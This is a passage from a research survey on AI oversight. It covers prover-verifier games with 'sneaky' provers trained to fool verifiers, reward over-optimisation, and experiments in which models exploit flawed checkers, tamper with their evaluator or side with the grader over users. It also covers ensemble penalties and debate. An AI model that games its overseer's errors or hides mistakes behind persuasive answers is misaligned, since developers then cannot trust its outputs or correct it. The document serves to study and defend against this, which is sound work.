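| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The most persuasive version of the wrong answer gets a higher reward than either of the unpersuasive ones, despite the minus sign in the last column, which penalizes persuasiveness. This is true of any group of four versions that keep the solver's answer, because none of four numbers can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above their average, so the penalty never reaches 2. The reward is highest for a version only just more convincing than average, but every above-average version gets a higher reward than every below-average one. A translation that makes the solver's mistake easy to see is likely to score low with the verifier and so get the worst reward available.

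With these settings, only the verifier can defend against persuasive wrong answers, because it is trained to label such translations as wrong. If developers wanted the translator to expose mistakes, they could instead reward it for low scores when the solver is wrong. But a translator often can't tell whether the solver is wrong, and one that can tell could signal it with a deliberately absurd proof.

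Kim and Lee ran no human tests. They judged legibility from sample outputs, which generally became shorter and more structured. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. By round 8, the faithful translator gives 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and then writes "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps and ends with "Answer: 126 books". Every calculation shown in the two solutions is correct, but both omit the addition needed to tell which answer is right. The faithful translator's shorter solution therefore leaves the reader with more to do than the solver's original, which included the addition.

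Separating the two jobs also means the final text may not describe how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this for their purpose because a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. They also see an advantage in leaving the original reasoning alone, since training it to look good could encourage a model to hide its intentions. An overseer who wants to know why the system chose an answer would still need the original reasoning.

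### Games that keep the checker

Several later projects use a sneaky generator mainly to train a better checker, and don't try to make the prover's writing clearer. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the sneaky model rewrites a correct step from a solution to include a mistake, and a critic tries to catch the mistake. To confirm that the altered step is harmful, another model completes the solution several times from each version. The pair counts only if completions from the original step reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and those from the altered step never do. After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%.

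Chen and colleagues found that training went better when the opponents were evenly matched. After one round, the sneaky model was weaker than the latest critic, so they had it play against the previous critic to produce the next round's training data. The critic learns little from a game if one side nearly always wins, which may partly explain why verifier size mattered so much in Kirchner and colleagues' results.

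*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game to train a model that scores individual steps of reasoning. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that fools the scorer, 0 for a wrong step that doesn't, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the scorer's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier generators, so that the scorer can still catch the kinds of errors it saw earlier in training. When other models used the scorer to guide their reasoning, they solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than when they used the strongest competing method.

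When one model both writes and judges solutions, it can make the judging easier by writing worse ones. *$V_1$* (2026) calls this an "Empty Solution Loop". If verifier training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the model can produce empty or obviously wrong ones, score them near zero and earn a high reward for judging them accurately. The signed margin and the log score have the same loophole. To prevent this, *$V_1$* trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues' game avoids the problem by never rewarding the prover for the verifier's accuracy.

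In most of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions, and they base the reward on the verifier's worst mistakes instead of its average performance. In one task, the verifier must decide whether two networks of points have the same structure. It can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other, which it couldn't do without sending messages. In a more realistic test, GPT-4o provers argued about whether Python programs contained bugs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier. Every form of the game improved on a verifier trained alone, and the forms with questions improved accuracy the most, by about 11%.

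*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on a prover-verifier game for classification called Merlin–Arthur, in which a helpful and a deceptive prover each show the verifier selected features of an input, and the verifier may answer "don't know". Its guarantees have a gap, because under some conditions the helpful prover can do well on ordinary tests of completeness and soundness using features that are equally common in both classes and so don't indicate the class on their own.

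All of these methods train the verifier or the prover in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts them with *self-proving models*, which are trained to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that questions the model about each answer. That verifier has to be sound against every possible prover, which is much stronger protection than holding up against a few trained attackers, but someone has to be able to write down the verification procedure.

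### What the games require

All of this training needs a way to determine what is correct. Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee, used known final answers. Hammond and Adam-Day used programs with test cases, Juneja and colleagues compared altered steps with reference solutions, and Chen and colleagues checked whether a solver could still reach the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues say their method should extend to any subject with a finite set of possible final answers. Where labels are missing, they suggest using signals such as whether repeated attempts agree, but they haven't tested this in the game.

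The games also need problems whose answers people can justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which is easy for most people but very hard to justify in writing. A prover trained to justify such a judgement might learn to list plausible features that had little to do with it. Grade-school mathematics is nearly the opposite, because each step is short and a reader can check it using only the problem and simple arithmetic.

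Even a successful game gives assurance only against the provers it was designed for. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness against models of the same family as the helpful prover, so a developer who replaces the prover with a more capable model has to test the verifier again. The training also produces a model skilled at writing convincing falsehoods. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to train better critics, while Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to persuade, even if only other models, could lead to people being manipulated.

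## When does rewarding confidence teach the generator to exploit the overseer's errors?

A generator can learn to write the same kind of solution as a sneaky prover, even without the sneaky prover's instructions to fool the verifier, because some bad outputs get high scores and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Whether this happens depends largely on how often the generator happens to produce those outputs and how their scores compare with those of honest solutions.

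### Where confident errors come from

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images to raise a classifier's confidence. For each class, their algorithm kept the image that the classifier scored highest, made small random changes to it, and kept the new version if it scored higher. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that looked like static to people but that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Changing individual pixels was less effective against ImageNet classifiers, but when the algorithm built images out of regular patterns, the median confidence reached about 88%, and most of the images were unrecognisable.

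Their explanation was that these classifiers learn only what separates one class from another. An image can be far on the "starfish" side of every boundary without looking like a starfish.

Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019) that such regions always exist for ReLU networks, a common type. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network of these units computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters one piece and stays there, and each class's score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the leading class's probability approaches 1.

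Suppose an overseer's log-odds are 1 + 0.5t at a distance t beyond the last bend. The acceptance score v is then 0.73 at t = 0, 0.998 at t = 10 and 0.99998 at t = 20. There are no training data near t = 20, so the near-certainty there comes only from the slope of the last linear piece.

The proof doesn't cover language models that judge text, because words can't be scaled up and these models contain layers that are not piecewise linear. The evidence for these models is experimental. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In one of these studies, researchers gave language-model judges short strings that contained no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These are older models, but larger judges were not reliably safer.

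### Choosing the best of many samples

Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong yet gets the overseer's top score. A developer who draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score picks such an error with probability

1 − 0.999^n.

That is 0.1% for one output, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The generator doesn't change during this procedure and doesn't have to intend to deceive.

The same arithmetic explains why the problem is easy to miss. Suppose that half of the outputs are right, 49.9% are obvious mistakes that the overseer always scores below the right ones, and the remaining 0.1% are mistakes that it always scores above them. The chance that the top-scored of n outputs is right is then 0.999^n − 0.499^n.

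| Outputs drawn | Selected output is a persuasive error | Selected output is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

This overseer judges 99.9% of the outputs correctly. Picking the output it scores highest works very well with ten samples, but with 1,000 samples it is worse than picking at random. A developer who tested the method with ten samples and then bought more computing power to draw many more would get worse answers with higher scores.

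Capping the score helps only when the generator can produce right outputs. If every right output reaches the cap, a persuasive error can only tie with them, and breaking ties at random selects the error about once in 500 times, however many outputs the developer draws. On a problem that the generator can't solve, there are no right outputs to tie with the error, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is still a persuasive error 63% of the time.

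Heavy selection therefore depends on how well the overseer judges the outputs it scores highest, which ordinary accuracy barely measures. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach by selecting with an imperfect verifier depends on how many right answers the verifier accepts when its threshold is so strict that it accepts almost no wrong ones. Tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy.

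### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

Kirchner and colleagues tried training a prover with no reward except the verifier's score. They removed the helpful and sneaky roles and kept only the usual small penalty for drifting from the starting model. They call this *iterative goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Each round had three steps:

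1. Train the prover on the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions to the training problems are right, averaged over the last 80 steps.
2. Collect solutions from every saved stage of that run, using the verifier's own set of problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
3. Mix these into the verifier's training data, without increasing the number of solutions per problem, and train the verifier for the next round.

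The prover's accuracy peaked and then collapsed as it was trained toward a higher score. Retraining the verifier generally delayed the collapse, most of all for verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's pretraining compute. Among verifiers with up to 1/100 of the compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds of retraining before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. Retraining helped less when the verifier had 1/1,000 of the compute or less, or was as large as the prover. At 1/1,000, some of the gain disappeared in later rounds. The prover reached a higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers.

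The result is more hopeful than the word "collapse" suggests, since an overseer that learns from its generator's mistakes can become much harder to exploit, even without a sneaky prover. But the standard was lenient, because a prover whose accuracy fell from 60% to 25% would not have counted as collapsed, and a developer with more computing power could train for longer than 8,000 steps.

The verifiers also improved only partly against other opponents. They were only sometimes harder to fool than before when the researchers attacked them with provers trained on the two rewards from the ordinary game. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the highest-scoring solution was right more often in later rounds. In a pilot study with design flaws, people judged the solutions about equally well throughout, so there is no good evidence that the writing became clearer.

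The researchers could compute the prover's reward without true labels, but they needed labels to retrain the verifier and to know when to stop. A developer without labels would have seen only that the score was rising.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) had earlier traced this rise and fall more precisely. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

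They measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The gold score, counted from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they diminish. Their values depend on the method and the proxy, and change smoothly with the proxy's size. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β would therefore double both the distance the generator can safely move and the maximum gain.

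For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 1.9 for 100 samples and 2.4 for 1,000. Ten times as much sampling moves the outputs only a little further. Reinforcement learning doesn't slow down in this way, and it can move a generator much further for the same amount of computation. Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, and its effect was similar to stopping training early.

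Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave better results. But a developer training on a real overseer's score sees only the proxy curve, which keeps rising after true quality peaks. The experiment also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, because an answer that both models overrate looks like a real improvement. Over-optimisation could therefore start earlier than these curves indicate.

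### Errors that training finds and errors it leaves alone

Later work has moved from models of human preference to checkers that many expected to be hard to game, such as programs that compare a final answer with a key. These checkers also make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

Random mistakes are the milder kind. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with no pattern to either. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. Most current training algorithms compare answers with one another, so what matters is the difference of 0.7. In general it is

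J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

An analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops if J is 0 and reverses if J is negative. Their experiments on code generation mostly matched this prediction, although wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them at the same J.

Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still went from solving 5% of a set of mathematics problems to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, so J alone doesn't predict whether a model will tolerate the noise.

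The results are very different when the generator can trigger the overseer's mistake on demand. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A flaw tied to a certain opening phrase left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. They found that the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much more reward it earned by using it.

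The unexploited flaw suggests that the danger is greatest when honest work earns little reward. A trick that works half the time earns less than honest work for a model that can learn to solve most of the problems, but more for one that can solve only a tenth of them. Other experiments in the review fit this pattern. When models could tamper with the program that evaluated them, their early attempts at cheating failed and they went back to honest work. They later cheated successfully, most readily where honest reward was scarce.

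Whether a generator learns to exploit an overseer's errors also depends partly on chance. In one experiment with a language-model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps and onto outputs that didn't attempt the problem. The other five never settled on the flaw. In another experiment, researchers gave judges eight hidden biases. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the next run will also avoid it.

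A confidence reward is probably riskier than the yes-or-no verdicts in most of these studies, because an acceptance score gives partial credit, which lets training approach a flaw in the overseer gradually. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm found its images this way.

Some flaws stay harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The flawed tests raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The model had apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that passed the tests.

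An overseer's accuracy before training only roughly predicts which outcome to expect. In one comparison, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, and judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But in another study, replacing a verifier with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 percentage points. A judge that worked through checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but still trained better models. Accuracy can also fall as the generator improves. One verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. That experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it shows that better writing can make an overseer less accurate even before the generator is trained to raise the overseer's score.

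Nearly all of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Learning to side with the grader

In all of these experiments, the generator learned a particular trick. It could also learn the more general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a test for this strategy.

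Pleasing a grader and helping a user often look the same. If a model adopts a style of code after researchers convince it that its grader prefers that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. They trained the models further on synthetic documents that described these preferences as facts, so the test prompt didn't have to mention them.

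They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The evidence is limited to one run of one model with artificial beliefs, but it bears directly on confidence rewards. A generator that has learned only a single trick has to come across the next one by chance, whereas one that acts on its beliefs about the grader could use anything it knows about the grader's weaknesses, including things it read long before this training began.

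### Can the overseer stay ahead?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its overseer's errors even if the model never plans to. Suppose a line of reasoning about some unrelated subject happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The output gets a high reward, and the next update makes that reasoning more likely. An overseer that can read the model's thoughts has a good defence against the planned deception that discussions of AI often focus on, but it would find no hostile intent here, because the optimisation pressure comes from the training process. Even a crude training process can find such flaws, because with enough computation it can try far more outputs than any scheming model would consider.

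One reply is that training changes a model gradually, so developers can save versions along the way. When they find a problem, they can go back to a version from before it appeared and retrain from there with a better overseer. But this requires someone to notice the problem, which a confident error prevents. The approach would work well for a flaw that first makes the overseer doubtful and only later convinces it, but rewarding confidence trains the generator to avoid the doubtful stage.

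Another response is to keep retraining the overseer on the outputs that fooled it. Iterative goodharting supports this, as does an experiment by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review. Li and colleagues trained a judge on strings known to fool it, then used it to train a generator. The average number of wrongly accepted outputs per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had previously collapsed did so again. When the researchers then searched the retrained judges for new weaknesses, they found strings that the judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The retrained judge held up better against the generator it was used to train, but it still had flaws that a more thorough search could find.

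Developers could also check some outputs against a trusted source of true answers. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was enough to get a model past a plateau, though more slowly than normal. Preventing a full collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Using a perfect checker that often would be difficult when outputs take a lot of work to check.

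A stronger overseer may only change which errors the generator exploits. In one set of experiments, models exploited judges of every size if the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the judges did reason, the trained model's outputs fooled the more capable "gold" judge used to measure real quality. On a creative-writing test, a judge the model had fooled preferred its outputs in 90% of comparisons. Combining several overseers has similar limits if they make the same mistakes.

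The most ambitious proposals try to strengthen the overseer along with the generator. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to point out the other's errors to a weaker judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes what debate would need to reward superhuman systems correctly. Training would have to explore enough of the possible arguments, the human judges would have to give good answers, and researchers would have to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that even a capable opponent can't locate. If all this held, continued training could correct the remaining faults in settings where no single mistake is a disaster. The overseer can therefore be flawed, as long as someone discovers the mistakes afterwards.

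Geoffrey Irving, one of the people behind that proposal, debated oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans. In *Transcript* (2026), the record edited by the LessWrong user gustaf, Yudkowsky suggests that aligning superhuman AI is beyond what current human institutions can do, and Irving signals strong disagreement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the practice of training models on human feedback, takes a view somewhere between the two. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for exploited rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

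The experiments show that retraining can keep a weaker overseer ahead of one generator for thousands of steps on tasks with known answers. They can't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving, which is about systems whose answers nobody can look up.

### When gaming is cheaper than improving

Whether a generator learns to improve its outputs or to exploit the overseer's errors also depends on what the overseer looks at. Researchers in strategic classification have worked out a condition for this.

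Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student with a limited amount of effort. Studying improves both exam and homework marks. Cheating improves only the exam, and copying improves only the homework. Let p be the exam improvement from an hour of studying as a fraction of the improvement from an hour of cheating, and let q be the equivalent fraction for homework and copying. A teacher who sees only the marks can choose weights that make studying the best option if

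p + q ≥ 1,

and otherwise no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will do it. To see why, choose the weights so that an hour of cheating and an hour of copying each earn one point. An hour of studying then earns p + q points. Shifting weight towards the exam makes cheating more attractive compared with studying, and shifting it towards homework does the same for copying.

The overseer that scores solutions as 3a + 4b − 5, where a counts calculations and b counts checks, faces the same problem. Suppose a given amount of effort adds two calculations and two checks if the generator does real work, but either three empty calculations or three sentences that only look like checks if it pads. Then p + q = 4/3, and real work scores highest under the current weights, gaining 14 points while padding gains 9 or 12. If the same effort produces five pieces of padding, p + q falls to 0.8. Fake checks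 then gain 20 points, and no other weights would make real work score highest.

A language model can easily pad its output, so an overseer that counts surface features is in the second situation. Its developer needs it to check features that are harder to fake. For instance, an overseer that recalculates every line gives no credit for an incorrect multiplication.

Although a generator in training doesn't budget its effort, the rarity of a behavior affects what it learns much as the effort required affects what a student does. If a model often writes assured sentences and seldom finds real proofs, it can learn to sound assured more easily than it can learn to find proofs.

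In *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) define *improving* as changing a feature that causes the outcome a classifier predicts, and *gaming* as changing a feature that only accompanies that outcome. An assured tone may accompany a right answer but, unlike correct multiplication, it doesn't help cause one.

An overseer trained to predict correctness will use both kinds of feature, since both predict it. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. This generally requires deliberately changing a feature and seeing whether the outcome changes, not just collecting more ordinary outputs.

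For written answers, that experiment is fairly easy to run. Gupta and Joshi describe one on a model trained against a scorer that marks individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. To the extent that the rephrasing preserved the logic, that part of the gain came from wording.

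## Does penalising the overseer's uncertainty keep the generator honest?

When an overseer is confidently wrong, its uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. If a developer trains several overseers separately, they may disagree about an output that exploits one of them, and the developer can then penalise the generator for the disagreement.

Agreement among overseers is different from each overseer's confidence. If three overseers each give an output an acceptance score of 0.5, they agree perfectly, but none of them can classify it. If their scores are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, each overseer is almost certain, and at least one is badly wrong.

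### Paying the generator for agreement

Most of this research uses *reward models*, which are language models adapted to output a single number for the quality of an answer. They learn from pairs of answers in which a person or a larger model preferred one to the other. A group of reward models is called an *ensemble*. There are three common ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward:

- The *mean* is the average score, μ.
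- The *variance penalty* pays μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, σ, instead.
- The *worst case* is the lowest score.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
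| Sound and ordinary | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Bad, overrated mainly by one model | 1.4, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Ranking by mean score puts the contested answer above the sound one. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score reverses that order, but the variance penalty does so only if λ is above about 0.6. The shared mistake ranks first under all of these rules.

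These rules also need the reward models to share a scale, which training on pairs doesn't guarantee. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore kept scores centred on zero with a small penalty like the one Kirchner and colleagues used for their verifier.

The worst-case rule comes closest to a reward for being easy to classify. If the lowest score is above the bar for acceptance, every overseer accepts the answer, so the verdict doesn't depend on which overseer the developer trained. The rule also avoids the loophole in the signed margin, because an absurd answer earns nothing for being easy to reject. A penalty on spread, by contrast, is zero for an answer that all the overseers find borderline, so it rewards agreement even when no overseer is confident. A generator can reduce the spread by explaining itself clearly, by avoiding content on which the overseers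 differ, or by finding a mistake they all make.

### What the first experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model replaced human raters. In some tests, the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people.

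When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model if the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher if they were noisy. With noisy labels, the plain mean still led to over-optimisation, but the variance penalty and the worst case did not. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty and the worst case reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

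In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the computing resources that an ensemble of reward models needs. They kept one language model fixed and trained five small sets of additional weights for it. These sets came out too similar, so the researchers added a training term to make them differ more. With Llama 2 7B as the base, the ensemble predicted human preferences correctly 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model.

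Averaging the five scores still led to marked over-optimisation on a summarising task, but subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation eliminated it. The generator then scored lower on its own reward models but higher on the larger model that stood in for true quality. The five sets of weights had to differ for their disagreement to be informative. Without the extra training term, disagreement rose sharply early in training, so it was little help in telling good answers from the over-optimised ones that came later.

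Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of the differences matters. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each copy as a reward model five times. For each task and model size, this gave 25 reward models with almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

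They then used the reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the generator's default summaries.

| Reward models used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how training had changed the generators and found flaws that even the most varied ensembles missed. An assistant trained to be helpful began writing about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual consistency. All the reward models scored these changes favourably, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

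An ensemble's uncertainty tends to be high near the boundary between good and bad outputs, where small differences between the models change the verdict. Far from the training data, it can be low because the models all extend the same trend. For example, if preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones, every model may learn to favour longer summaries, even ones far longer than any in its training data.

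Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found the same weakness in ensembles of four reward models. Most of the conventional methods they tested, including penalising variance and using the worst-case score, still over-optimised. They also found that a reward model agreed with the model standing in for true quality on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers used only word choices its training data supported, but on only 58.1% when they did not, compared with 50% for guessing.

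They therefore penalised unfamiliarity directly. Their reward model also learned to predict the next piece of text in its own training data, and the generator lost reward for choices that this data didn't support. True quality then rose throughout training with reward models of three sizes.

The reward models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. More recent work has clarified what the penalties assume and why they miss shared mistakes.

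### From a single score to a distribution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards an answer might deserve. An ensemble gives a rough version of this distribution, with equal weight on each member's score. To get a cautious reward from it, they imagine an adversary who may swap p for a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and p. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the *effective reward*:

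−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the reward and E is the average over p.

The older rules are special cases of this formula. If β is very large, departing from p costs the adversary too much, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If p is a bell curve, the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the contested answer with scores of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, the full formula gives 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 0.51 at β = 0.1. The bell-curve version gives 0.07 at β = 0.1, which is lower than any of the three scores. A shared score of 1.2 stays at 1.2 whatever β is.

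Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to the strength of the drift penalty, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. The resulting default for λ can be far from what has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with a drift penalty of 0.01, for which the default would be 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuned values of λ may be making up for badly calibrated reward models, and that calibration becomes essential if developers use the default. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

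Their paper also derives a reward from a Bayesian argument instead of by assuming an adversary. This reward, β log E[e^(r/β)], rises above the mean when there is uncertainty. Penalising uncertainty is therefore a choice, and a developer who makes it is judging that being fooled is worse than missing an excellent answer.

### Mistakes that every overseer shares

No penalty on disagreement can remove an error that all the overseers make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this by writing each of J judges' scores as the answer's true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u. If these errors are independent, then

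variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the first expression but leaves Var(c) as it was. The second expression doesn't contain c at all.

The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to detect an error that all the judges share, because no calculation from their scores can reveal it. If an answer's true quality were one point lower than the developer believes, and every judge's error were one point higher, all the scores would be the same.

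Shared errors also reduce how much a large panel is worth. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then J judges provide as much information as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. If further judges were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons they made between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

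Overseers trained on the same data are especially likely to share errors because they learn from the same mistaken labels. If hurried raters preferred confident-sounding answers, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all overvalue a confident tone. Changing the random seed shows how much a verdict depends on chance in training, but not whether the labels were right. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that under the mean rule, as the number n of reward models grows, the generator's true quality approaches what it would be if trained on their long-run average score, at a rate of 1/√n. A larger ensemble therefore brings the generator closer to the ideal result if that average is correct, but closer to a biased result if the average is biased.

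Using overseers from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports errors shared by two kinds of judge, which persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced models. Possible causes include similar training, an overly literal reading of the marking criteria and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data couldn't separate these.

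Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each problem from a very weak generator, which had produced a correct answer to about 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Selecting by the lowest score and selecting with a penalty for uncertainty each gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The test was small and correct answers were rare, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

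### What the penalty costs

Scores of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 may come from a bad answer that one model overrated, or from a good answer that only one model scored correctly. The penalty treats both the same way. Zhai and colleagues suspect that their penalty limited the generator's exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad. They also list excessive caution as a limitation, particularly for good answers that differ only a little from familiar ones.

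The worst-case rule can be even harsher, since one overseer with a poor grasp of a subject can veto every good answer on it. Penalising unfamiliarity has a similar drawback. Dai and colleagues' method does not penalise familiar answers, but steers the generator away from any kind of answer missing from the reward model's data, including a new and correct proof.

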